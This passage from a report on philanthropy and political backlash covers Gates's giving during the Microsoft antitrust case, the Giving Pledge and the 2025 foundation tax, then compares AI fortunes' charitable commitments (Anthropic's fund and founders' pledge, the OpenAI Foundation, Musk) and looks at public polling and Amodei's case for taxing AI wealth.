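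The Initiative used this political freedom in 2020, when its advocacy arm put millions of dollars into an unsuccessful campaign for higher commercial property taxes in California. A private foundation could not have done so, because the 1969 Act treats such campaigning as lobbying. The Initiative also runs a private foundation, so its owners can choose the legal form that fits each task.

### Microsoft and the Gates Foundation

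Bill Gates is the closest later parallel to Rockefeller. He was the richest man in the country when the federal government sued to restrain his company, and he gave away billions of dollars while the case was in court.

The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. They accused it of illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems, mainly by using Windows to crush Netscape, whose web browser might have made Windows less important.

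| Date | Case against Microsoft | Gates's giving |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Microsoft settles an earlier federal case | Gates starts a family foundation with about $94 million |
| 1997 | The government accuses Microsoft of breaking the settlement | $200 million for computers in public libraries |
| May 1998 | The main lawsuit begins | |
| December 1998 | The trial is under way | $100 million for children's vaccines |
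| 1999 | The judge finds that Microsoft has a monopoly | More than $14 billion to his foundations |
| January 2000 | | The foundations merge, and Gates adds $5 billion |
| June 2000 | The judge orders a break-up | |
| June 2001 | An appeals court throws out the order | |
| November 2001 | The Justice Department settles | |

Critics noticed the timing of the gifts. Gates had done badly in a videotaped deposition, quibbling over the meaning of ordinary words, and the gifts gave newspapers something more flattering to report. Some also saw the library programme as marketing, since it introduced new computer users to Microsoft's software. Gates denied he was buying good publicity. He said he had always intended to give most of his money away, and that he and his wife Melinda had started early after reading about children dying of diseases that doctors in rich countries could easily prevent.

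The dates fit the account of Gates's critics, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that he was getting richer. *Forbes* put his fortune at $58 billion in 1998 and $85 billion in 1999, so he had far more to give in the year of his largest gifts. His later giving is better evidence against the critics' account. The case ended in a settlement he could accept, and he kept giving for more than two decades. In May 2025 he announced that the foundation would spend everything and close by the end of 2045. If he had wanted only to get through the trial, he could have stopped in 2002. The lawsuit may still have affected when he announced particular gifts.

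The gifts do not explain why Microsoft avoided a break-up. In 2001 the appeals court unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the Sherman Act, as the Supreme Court had done with Standard Oil in 1911. It threw out the break-up order because Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had talked privately to reporters about the case. That September the Justice Department, now under President George W. Bush, said it would no longer seek a break-up. The settlement made Microsoft share technical information and let computer makers install rival software. Microsoft had also greatly expanded its lobbying in Washington during the case, which would have been a more direct source of any political influence than the gifts. In 2004, when Gates's foundation was already famous for its work on global health, the European Commission still fined Microsoft a record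 €497 million.

Gates faced less political hostility than Rockefeller, but his gifts were not the only possible reason. In Gallup polls during the antitrust case, most Americans viewed him favourably, and Microsoft had no deadly labour conflict like those at Homestead and Ludlow. The gifts may have helped him keep that goodwill, but he had much of it before he made the largest ones.

### Research on what giving buys

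A single fortune cannot show how often donors give for political reasons. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and colleagues matched grants from the foundations of large American companies to congressional districts and recorded which committees each district's representative sat on. If a company gives purely for charitable reasons, its grants to a district should not rise because the local representative joins a committee that oversees the company's business.

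The researchers found that they did rise, and that campaign contributions from the company's political action committee followed the same pattern. Grants to a district also fell for a time when its representative left Congress. Charities with personal links to members of Congress attracted money in a similar way. The team estimated from these patterns that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That amount is about two and a half times what companies give through their political action committees, and equal to 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying.

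Comparing the same district before and after a committee change rules out many innocent explanations, such as a company giving more where it has a factory. But the study measures corporate grants and does not show that they changed any legislator's vote. The 6.3% is also an estimate that depends on a statistical model, and it implies that the great majority of corporate giving has other motives.

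A second paper, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same researchers and Brad Hackinen, comes closer to measuring an effect. Before a federal agency issues a regulation, it publishes a draft and invites comments. The team compared the wording of comments that companies and non-profits submitted from 2003 to 2016. Soon after receiving a grant from a company, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

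Washington Gladden complained that recipients kept silent. *Hall of Mirrors* suggests that they may go further and speak up for a donor, and that officials may mistake them for independent voices. The study cannot show whether a grant changed a non-profit's opinions or paid for it to express opinions it already held. An agency may also discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it.

Both papers are about companies, whose foundations have corporate budgets and business interests, so their findings may not apply to a founder giving away a personal fortune. It matters more for this history whether a billionaire's gifts make voters less willing to tax billionaires. A survey experiment could test this by telling half the participants about the gifts, but there is little evidence from such experiments. In related studies, the psychologists Jesse Walker, Stephanie Tepper and Thomas Gilovich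 (2021) found that people tolerate inequality more when they think about one rich individual than about the rich as a group. Famous gifts might have the same effect because they draw attention to individuals, but the studies did not test gifts.

### The Giving Pledge

Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010, asking billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Carnegie's 1889 essay helped inspire the pledge, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *‘The man who dies rich dies disgraced’* that Carnegie wanted the rich to give away nearly everything before they died. Lichtenberg also treats the modern reliance on foundations as a departure from Carnegie, which is less convincing, since Carnegie put much of his own remaining fortune into a foundation in 1911.

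The Giving Pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the promise "a moral commitment – not a legally binding one". A signer can withdraw or do nothing. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed.

The Institute for Policy Studies' *Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) followed the 57 American signers of 2010. It found that only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283% since they signed. The pledge lets people wait until they die to give, which weakens these figures as evidence of bad faith. The 22 signers who had died are a fairer test, and only 8 of them had given away half or more, including through their estates.

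The original signers had given an estimated $206 billion by then, about 80% of it to private foundations. Some of that money had reached working charities and some was still in endowments, although the living signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023, well above the legal minimum. Taryn Jensen, who was running the pledge, told Angelo for *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (2026) that many signers had already met their commitments. She did not name them, and the pledge's loose terms make her claim hard to check.

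It is also unclear how much of the giving the pledge caused. Its signers made up about 14% of American billionaires in 2010 and almost 13% in 2025, so the norm had not spread. George Soros never signed, but *Forbes* estimates that he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett (reported in Fortune, 2026). Buffett has given more in dollars, over $60 billion, but his shares have risen faster than he could give them away.

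Some billionaires have turned against the Giving Pledge. Just 4 people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* that he had urged signers to withdraw, and he warned Elon Musk that his money would go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the letter from Coinbase chief Brian Armstrong disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024. Coinbase is a cryptocurrency exchange. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle said in 2025 that he was "amending" his promise to let him fund for-profit ventures. In May 2026, according to Semafor, Jeff Bezos argued that his companies would do far more for society than his charity.

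Carnegie thought that a successful businessman still owed the public his surplus wealth. Thiel and Bezos are closer to saying that the business itself has already met that obligation. If many billionaires come to agree with them, fewer will respond to public hostility by giving money away.

### The 2025 tax on large foundations

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have replaced the flat 1.39% tax on foundations' investment income with rates that rose with their assets. *Tax Provisions in House-Passed Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025) gives the schedule:

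| Foundation's assets | Proposed rate |
|---|---|
| Under $50 million | 1.39% |
| $50 million to $250 million | 2.78% |
| $250 million to $5 billion | 5% |
| Over $5 billion | 10% |

A foundation with $10 billion that earned 7% in a year would have paid $70 million in tax instead of $9.7 million. The top rate was higher than the 7.5% that the House had wanted in 1969. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the increases would affect nearly 2,900 foundations, and officials estimated that they would raise $15.9 billion over ten years.

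The money would help to pay for President Donald Trump's tax cuts, but some supporters of the increase also disliked what the largest foundations funded. In 2021, before he became vice president, JD Vance attacked foundations for supporting racial justice groups and asked why the government gave them tax breaks "instead of taxing you more". Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who opposed the increase, said its real target was a handful of large foundations "accused of embracing and perpetuating certain woke policies". Cox and Reece had made similar complaints in the 1950s but proposed no such tax.

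Fortune's *600% tax hike on private foundations cut from Trump’s BBB* (2025), an Associated Press report, credits Young and Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma with getting the increase removed. Young had talked to a dozen foundations in Indiana, the home of the Lilly Endowment. Philanthropy Roundtable, a conservative donors' group, led a coalition that told Senate leaders the tax was "antithetical to conservative values". The Senate Finance Committee left the increase out of the text it published on 16 June, and Trump signed the law without it on 4 July.

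Conservative donors were probably the reason the Senate protected foundations. Republican senators had little reason to protect the liberal foundations that Vance had criticised, but they listened to foundations in their own states. Rich universities had fewer such allies, and the same law raised the tax on some of their investment income to as much as 8%.

The proposal also had a practical weakness. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, John Arnold did not necessarily oppose a higher tax but warned that foundations could escape it by moving money to donor-advised funds, which are exempt. The tax would have pushed more money into these funds, which have no payout rule and disclose less than foundations do.

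The 2025 law still reduced the value of the deduction for the highest earners, and companies can now deduct only gifts above 1% of their taxable income, according to the Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*. The foundation tax may also return. In June 2026, *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* (Cohn, 2026) reported that foundations' assets had reached nearly $2 trillion and that the administration was considering new taxes. The following month, the House Ways and Means Committee approved four bills on non-profits (EY, 2026). One of them, approved 23 to 15, would make charities report more about the projects whose money they handle for other groups.

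## How AI fortunes have been committed to public purposes

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had already promised most of their shares to charity, about half its staff had joined a scheme for donating theirs, and in October the company had announced a fund of its own. As Rao wrote in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026), the company was preparing the sale while public reactions to AI were growing more negative.

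A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and owns about a quarter of it. Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX also develops AI, has a foundation and has promised further gifts. Some of these donors have given up their shares permanently, while others can still change their minds.

| Commitment | Legal form | Who controls it | Does it bind? | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
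| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | LLC | Anthropic | The shares are in the fund, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic staff gifts and company match | Gifts of stock, including to donor-advised funds | Staff recommend grants | Yes, once a charity has the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Personal promises | Each founder | No | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 |
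| OpenAI Foundation | Charity | Its own board | Yes | Now |
| Musk Foundation | Private foundation | Musk and his fellow directors | Yes | Now |
| Musk's promise of SpaceX shares | Personal promise | Musk | No | When he transfers them |

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The fund is a limited liability company, so the payout and disclosure rules for foundations do not apply to it. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the fund. That was 5% of the company at the end of June, counting shares Anthropic might still have to issue. The shares carry no votes, like the stock the Fords left to their foundation.

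Anthropic gave its reasons in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Much of its useful work, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, also has commercial value and will stay inside the business. The fund can pay for things with no commercial value, including "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". The company's main example was help for workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. It promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

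Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity because it wanted to switch freely between forms of giving. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, says that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity cannot. That would help if the fund wanted to compensate people who lose work to AI. A charity can relieve poverty, but a programmer who loses a well-paid job may not be poor. Mittendorf calls such payments a "gray area" because their public benefit is less clear.

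Rockefeller's $100 million belonged to a separate institution once he had given it, whereas Anthropic still controls the shares because it owns the LLC that holds them. Mittendorf sees the announcement as mostly "an intention to do things in the future". The tax rules treat it similarly, giving Anthropic no deduction until shares reach a public charity. The Treasury has therefore not yet subsidised the fund, which weakens the case for imposing a foundation's duties on it now.

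The fund will also need cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's securities filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that shareholders should expect no dividends. The fund will therefore have to give shares away or sell them. If it followed the 5% payout rule for foundations, it would part with about 42 million shares a year.

### The rule for adding shares

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. According to a TechCrunch report that Canelakes cites, the baseline is the offering price of $83 a share, so the board could first add to the fund at $124.50. The shares almost reached that price within three weeks. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a brief report in a Chinese business newspaper, records a high of $124.17 on 4 December, followed by a fall to $114.44 the same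 morning.

Two per cent of the company is about 339 million shares at the June share count. At $124.50 each, they would be worth $42 billion, and the whole fund would be worth about $148 billion, compared with $70 billion at the offering price. The fund's value would have more than doubled while the share price rose by half. Other shareholders would pay for the addition, because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company.

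The board does not have to add anything when the price reaches a step. It is unclear how Anthropic will measure later steps. Suppose the shares triple to $249. If the steps are $41.50 apart, half the original $83 price, the price will have passed four steps and the board could add 8% of the company. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the price will have passed only two, and the board could add 4%. The difference would be worth about $169 billion. Anthropic has promised to publish its valuation milestones in the coming months.

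### Staff gifts and the match

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity. Canelakes reports that the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, so an early employee who pledges $1 million of stock can direct $4 million. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share.

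Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost of this generosity, which Anthropic records as a non-cash expense. Investors knew about the scheme before they bought, so they could allow for it in the price they paid. Early staff have a strong reason to give, because each dollar they pledge brings four dollars to a cause they choose.

Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and many employees cannot give away most of their shares before spring 2027. After that, some of the money may sit in donor-advised funds, which have no payout deadline, though the employees will not be able to take it back.

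### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) traces the pledge to a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price and $155 billion at $114.44 a share.

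In its securities filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Lawyers would use such wording to avoid creating an obligation by accident, so it is only weak evidence that anyone plans to back out. But the pledges have no more legal force than the Giving Pledge that Gates and Buffett started, although the promised share is 80% rather than half.

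A small part of the money has already gone into donor-advised funds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that such funds hold 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name. Amodei no longer owns these shares but still votes them under proxy agreements. They make up about 2% of his listed shares and were worth more than $500 million in early December.

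Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting its fund, the employees' gifts and the founders' pledge. The founders' pledge is about 8% of the company, so about two-fifths of the promised shares depend on promises the founders can withdraw.

### How the founders keep their votes

A founder normally loses votes by giving away shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a way around this, a single "Class F" share issued to an LLC that the seven founders own. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote in most shareholder votes. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they hold.

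A founder can stay in the LLC by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. Someone with 240 million shares could give away 235 million and have the same say as before. If all seven founders did this, they would own about 0.2% of the company and have a majority of the votes. The Fords had to keep 5% of their company's stock to keep control. If the founders carry out their pledge and go no further, they will keep about 2% of Anthropic between them.

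The founders' control has limits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

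This arrangement should make the founders more willing to give, since they do not have to hoard stock to keep control of their company. It also means that even large gifts will do little to satisfy people who object to their power. Roosevelt made that objection to inherited fortunes in 1935, and it was partly why Congress limited foundations' ownership of companies in 1969. That limit would hardly affect Anthropic's founders. If one of them put the whole 80% into a private foundation, the foundation would own about 1.1% of the company, and the law lets a foundation keep up to 2% regardless of how much its insiders hold.

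### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the company and would receive any profit above a cap on investors' returns. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares and proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company.

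OpenAI's restructuring plan needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where the nonprofit had its headquarters. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its managers sell its property too cheaply, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for protecting charitable assets. Both states examined the plan, and after talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

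In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general did not object, but they obtained conditions. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors must consider the company's mission and not its shareholders' returns.

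The foundation gave up its claim on profits above the ceiling in exchange for about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Whether it got a fair price depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The foundation did very well if profits never reach the old ceilings, but it may have given up most of a far larger sum if AI earns as much as OpenAI's founders once imagined.

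*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion. That figure implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI, which was its value at the time of the restructuring. Investors have since paid much higher prices, so the stake is probably worth more now.

The foundation has powers over OpenAI that Anthropic's fund does not have over Anthropic, and OpenAI cannot take back the foundation's shares. The foundation's independence is harder to judge because, when the new structure began, nearly all of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

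Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, so the 1969 rules for private foundations do not apply to it. A private foundation generally could not keep 26% of a company's voting stock, and would have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year on a stake of $130 billion. Public charity status depends partly on how widely an organization raises its money, so the foundation may not stay exempt from those rules.

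The OpenAI Foundation's grants so far are small compared with its stake in OpenAI. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, resilience against its risks and community programmes. One billion dollars is less than 1% of the stake. The foundation has also promised $25 billion in the longer run, with no deadline. The slow start is understandable because OpenAI shares are not yet listed on a stock exchange, though the company plans to go public in 2027.

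### Musk's foundation and Bezos's argument

The Musk Foundation is an ordinary private foundation with about $16 billion, according to a November 2026 report in *Fortune*. Musk spends about an hour a week on it, and most of its giving in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit. The 1969 rules require it to spend money, but they give donors a lot of freedom to choose organizations they are connected to.

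In October 2026 Musk also promised SpaceX shares to children. Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe the pledge as a departure for someone who "has tended to eschew traditional philanthropy". Musk had argued in 2022 that his companies were themselves a form of philanthropy because they served humanity. The pledge would go somewhat further, since the children would own part of the business as well as benefit from its products.

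Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, likewise thinks his companies benefit society more than his charity does. He may well be right about the total benefit. Hundreds of millions of people use Amazon, and a company has to offer something customers want in order to succeed, whereas a charity can run a programme for years that helps nobody.

But the comparison does not show what a billionaire should do with his shares, because Amazon would deliver the same parcels if Bezos gave half of his stock to a hospital. Bezos's argument works better for money that he would otherwise invest in a new business, such as his rocket company, because a gift would leave that business with less. The argument also leaves out people who cannot pay. A company has little reason to develop a medicine for people too poor to buy it, and Gates's foundation has spent much of its money on such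 people.

So far Bezos has used the argument to rank business above charity, but he still gives. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that he had donated $198.9 million of Amazon stock in two days.

### How the Anthropic fund compares with Rockefeller's

The value of Anthropic's fund changes by billions of dollars a week. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares fell to $73.85 in late November before recovering.

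| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 846.8 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offering, 18 November | $83.00 | $70.3 billion |
| Low, late November | $73.85 | $62.5 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $90.1 billion |
| Morning of 4 December | $114.44 | $96.9 billion |

The fund is far larger in dollars than the $100 million Rockefeller gave his foundation in its first year, but a fairer comparison accounts for the growth of the economy. The United States produced about $39 billion of goods and services in 1913 and will produce roughly $32 trillion in 2026. Annual federal spending has grown much faster, from about $700 million to about $7 trillion.

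| | Rockefeller's first $100 million | Anthropic fund at $83 | Anthropic fund at $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US output | 0.26% | 0.22% | 0.30% |
| Share of a year's federal spending | 14% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The two are almost the same size relative to the economy, but Anthropic's fund is about a tenth as large relative to the government. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations rivalled federal social spending in 1915, and no AI donor comes close to doing so today.

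People at Anthropic have promised a total of about $248 billion at the offering price, or nearly 0.8% of output. That total combines the fund, the employees' gifts, the match and the founders' pledge. But most of the money has yet to reach a charity, whereas Rockefeller had irrevocably given his to one.

### How fast donors could spend the money

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who runs the public goods programme at the payments company Stripe, published a rough estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to giving. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports the lower figure and calls the method "napkin math". The estimate is based on the valuations of the leading American AI companies and how much their owners intend to give, so it assumes that the valuations will hold and the owners will follow through.

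Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so Ransohoff's range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year would add between 6% and 16%. Anthropic's $248 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion total $378 billion. Donors would have to give away about a tenth of that every year to reach $37 billion, roughly twice the rate at which the largest private foundations give. At $100 billion a year, the money would run out in under four years unless the shares kept rising. Other AI fortunes would add to the total, but giving even $37 billion a year at a 5% rate would require $740 billion.

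Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act with more urgency, because many of them believe the technology is both extremely dangerous and enormously promising. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, also expects them to give quickly, though he has a commercial interest in saying so, since Anthropic's employees can use Daffy for their gifts.

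Spending the money well may be harder than giving it up. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest funders close to the AI industry, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Ransohoff's lower estimate is roughly fifty times the amount Coefficient Giving has directed in an average year.

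Some charities are preparing for donations from AI fortunes. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, but it can only expand if recipients have mobile phones to receive the money. This year it raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more phones, at about $15 each. Coefficient Giving has raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends effective charities, to $1 billion. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, is more cautious. Many groups like his belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. Its members learned not to depend on one donor when Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading backer, was found to have made his cryptocurrency fortune through fraud.

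### Who decides, and who benefits

Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's fund when some other billionaires were playing down the value of giving. He told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the company should avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors, who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give. The same assumption was the weakest step in Carnegie's essay. Buchanan would like the fund to support effective existing nonprofits, but he found the plan too abstract to judge and is waiting for evidence of what the fund does.

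Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, was harsher, accusing Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". He is right about control, since the company owns the fund. His complaint about disclosure may be premature, because Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's governance rules and a report on its public benefit work. By late November, the company had not named anyone to oversee the fund.

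For now, Anthropic's board is responsible, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its members. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell. Buchanan's worry about inexperienced donors therefore applies less to Anthropic than to most technology companies. But Shah and his fellow trustees do not answer to the public. In 1911 Rockefeller's advisers were willing to let public officials and university presidents veto new trustees of his foundation, and Anthropic has offered nothing similar.

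Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is a weak safeguard. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the test will come when providing that benefit is costly. If a fund held mostly shares, selling a large block while the price was low would be such a test, because the sale could hurt the company that owns the fund.

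The choice of beneficiaries could cause more trouble than the choice of managers. Anthropic gave the example of workers whom AI might harm, many of them presumably American. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work influences many of the likely donors, sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, which is mostly outside the United States. Others want to spend the money on animals or AI safety. These causes compete for the same money, and voters who feel threatened by AI may not think wild animals should come before them.

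Politicians have already noticed these commitments. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement to which several of Anthropic's founders have close ties. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's. Comparing health programmes requires some judgment of this kind, but it is easy to make one sound monstrous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one Anthropic founder will give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children.

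Anthropic's first local gifts were safer. In November it pledged $50 million, none of it from the Public Benefit Fund, to nonprofits in the San Francisco area through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the anti-poverty charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme.

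## How AI companies and founders have met demands for taxes and regulation

Anthropic made its first gifts to San Francisco charities when most Americans thought AI was bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% took that view and 42% thought AI was good. Besides making gifts, some owners of AI companies have responded to this hostility by proposing taxes they would have to pay themselves or asking for stricter regulation. Other technology billionaires have paid for a campaign to stop a tax.

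### What people object to

In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 73% saw a high risk that it would break into secure computer systems. About two-thirds opposed new data centres. Jones (2026) reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten opposed one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% want a slower pace.

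*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Even among people who used AI every day, 73% agreed. The last row of this table comes from that survey, and the other rows come from the ABC News poll.

| View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
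|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |
| High risk that AI increases inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |

Republicans worry much less about inequality than Democrats do, but two-thirds of Republicans want more regulation. This suggests that a safety law is more likely to win support from both parties than a tax on AI fortunes.

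Polls that ask directly about sharing AI wealth are harder to interpret. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey about making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would do. Support was still 64% when the question named Sanders, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to business, found that 65% thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth.

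But in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, people could choose any of seven policies, and the most popular, taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, was chosen by only 39.9%. People seem more willing to approve a plan that a pollster describes than to pick one from a list, so the 69% probably overstates how many would vote for Sanders's bill.

These complaints differ from those against Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel. Rockefeller's critics accused him of ruining specific competitors, and the men at Homestead were defending their own wages. Much of the anger at AI companies concerns harm that people expect, and most of those who fear for their jobs work for other employers. Carnegie could have settled with his workers by paying them more, but Anthropic can't settle that way with an accountant whose employer may replace her with software.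 The concentration of wealth is a more familiar grievance. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AI investment added about $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025.

Antitrust law is also a weaker threat to the newer AI companies than it was to Rockefeller. The clearest case against an AI developer is the Justice Department's suit against Google, which makes the Gemini models. The government won in 2024, but the case was about Google's search engine. In 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though he restricted exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its AI app. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google and with each other, so the government would struggle to show that either has a monopoly. A break-up would also not address the main complaints, because several small AI companies could replace as many workers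 as one large company and might take more risks to keep up with one another.

### Amodei's case for a good tax

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, while the economy could grow by 10% to 20% a year. He argues that with growth that fast, extreme inequality would be a greater danger than the slowdown that opponents of taxing the rich usually warn about. He thinks rich people have a duty to give, but that a problem of this size needs the government. He therefore supports progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies in particular.

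He also argues that other billionaires should support a good tax out of self-interest, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

The 1935 estate tax gives this argument some historical support, because Roosevelt proposed it while Huey Long was winning followers with a more radical plan. But "inevitably" is too strong, because a bad tax may never pass, whereas a billionaire who backs a good one is likely to pay it. Each billionaire would also prefer to leave the persuading to the others.

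In January, Amodei listed "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the proposals that would not solve the real problem. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested that the government could pay for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, but he has not said what rate a good tax would have.

How much Anthropic's seven founders would owe depends heavily on the kind of tax. Their shares were worth about $193 billion at the early December price of $114.44. The table compares a one-time 5% tax on that wealth with a ten-percentage-point increase in the capital gains rate. Both rates are examples, and the calculation treats the full value of the shares as gain.

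| Tax | Cost if the founders give nothing away | Cost if they first give away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of wealth | $9.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Higher capital gains tax, if they sell the rest | $19.3 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Higher capital gains tax, if they never sell | Nothing | Nothing |

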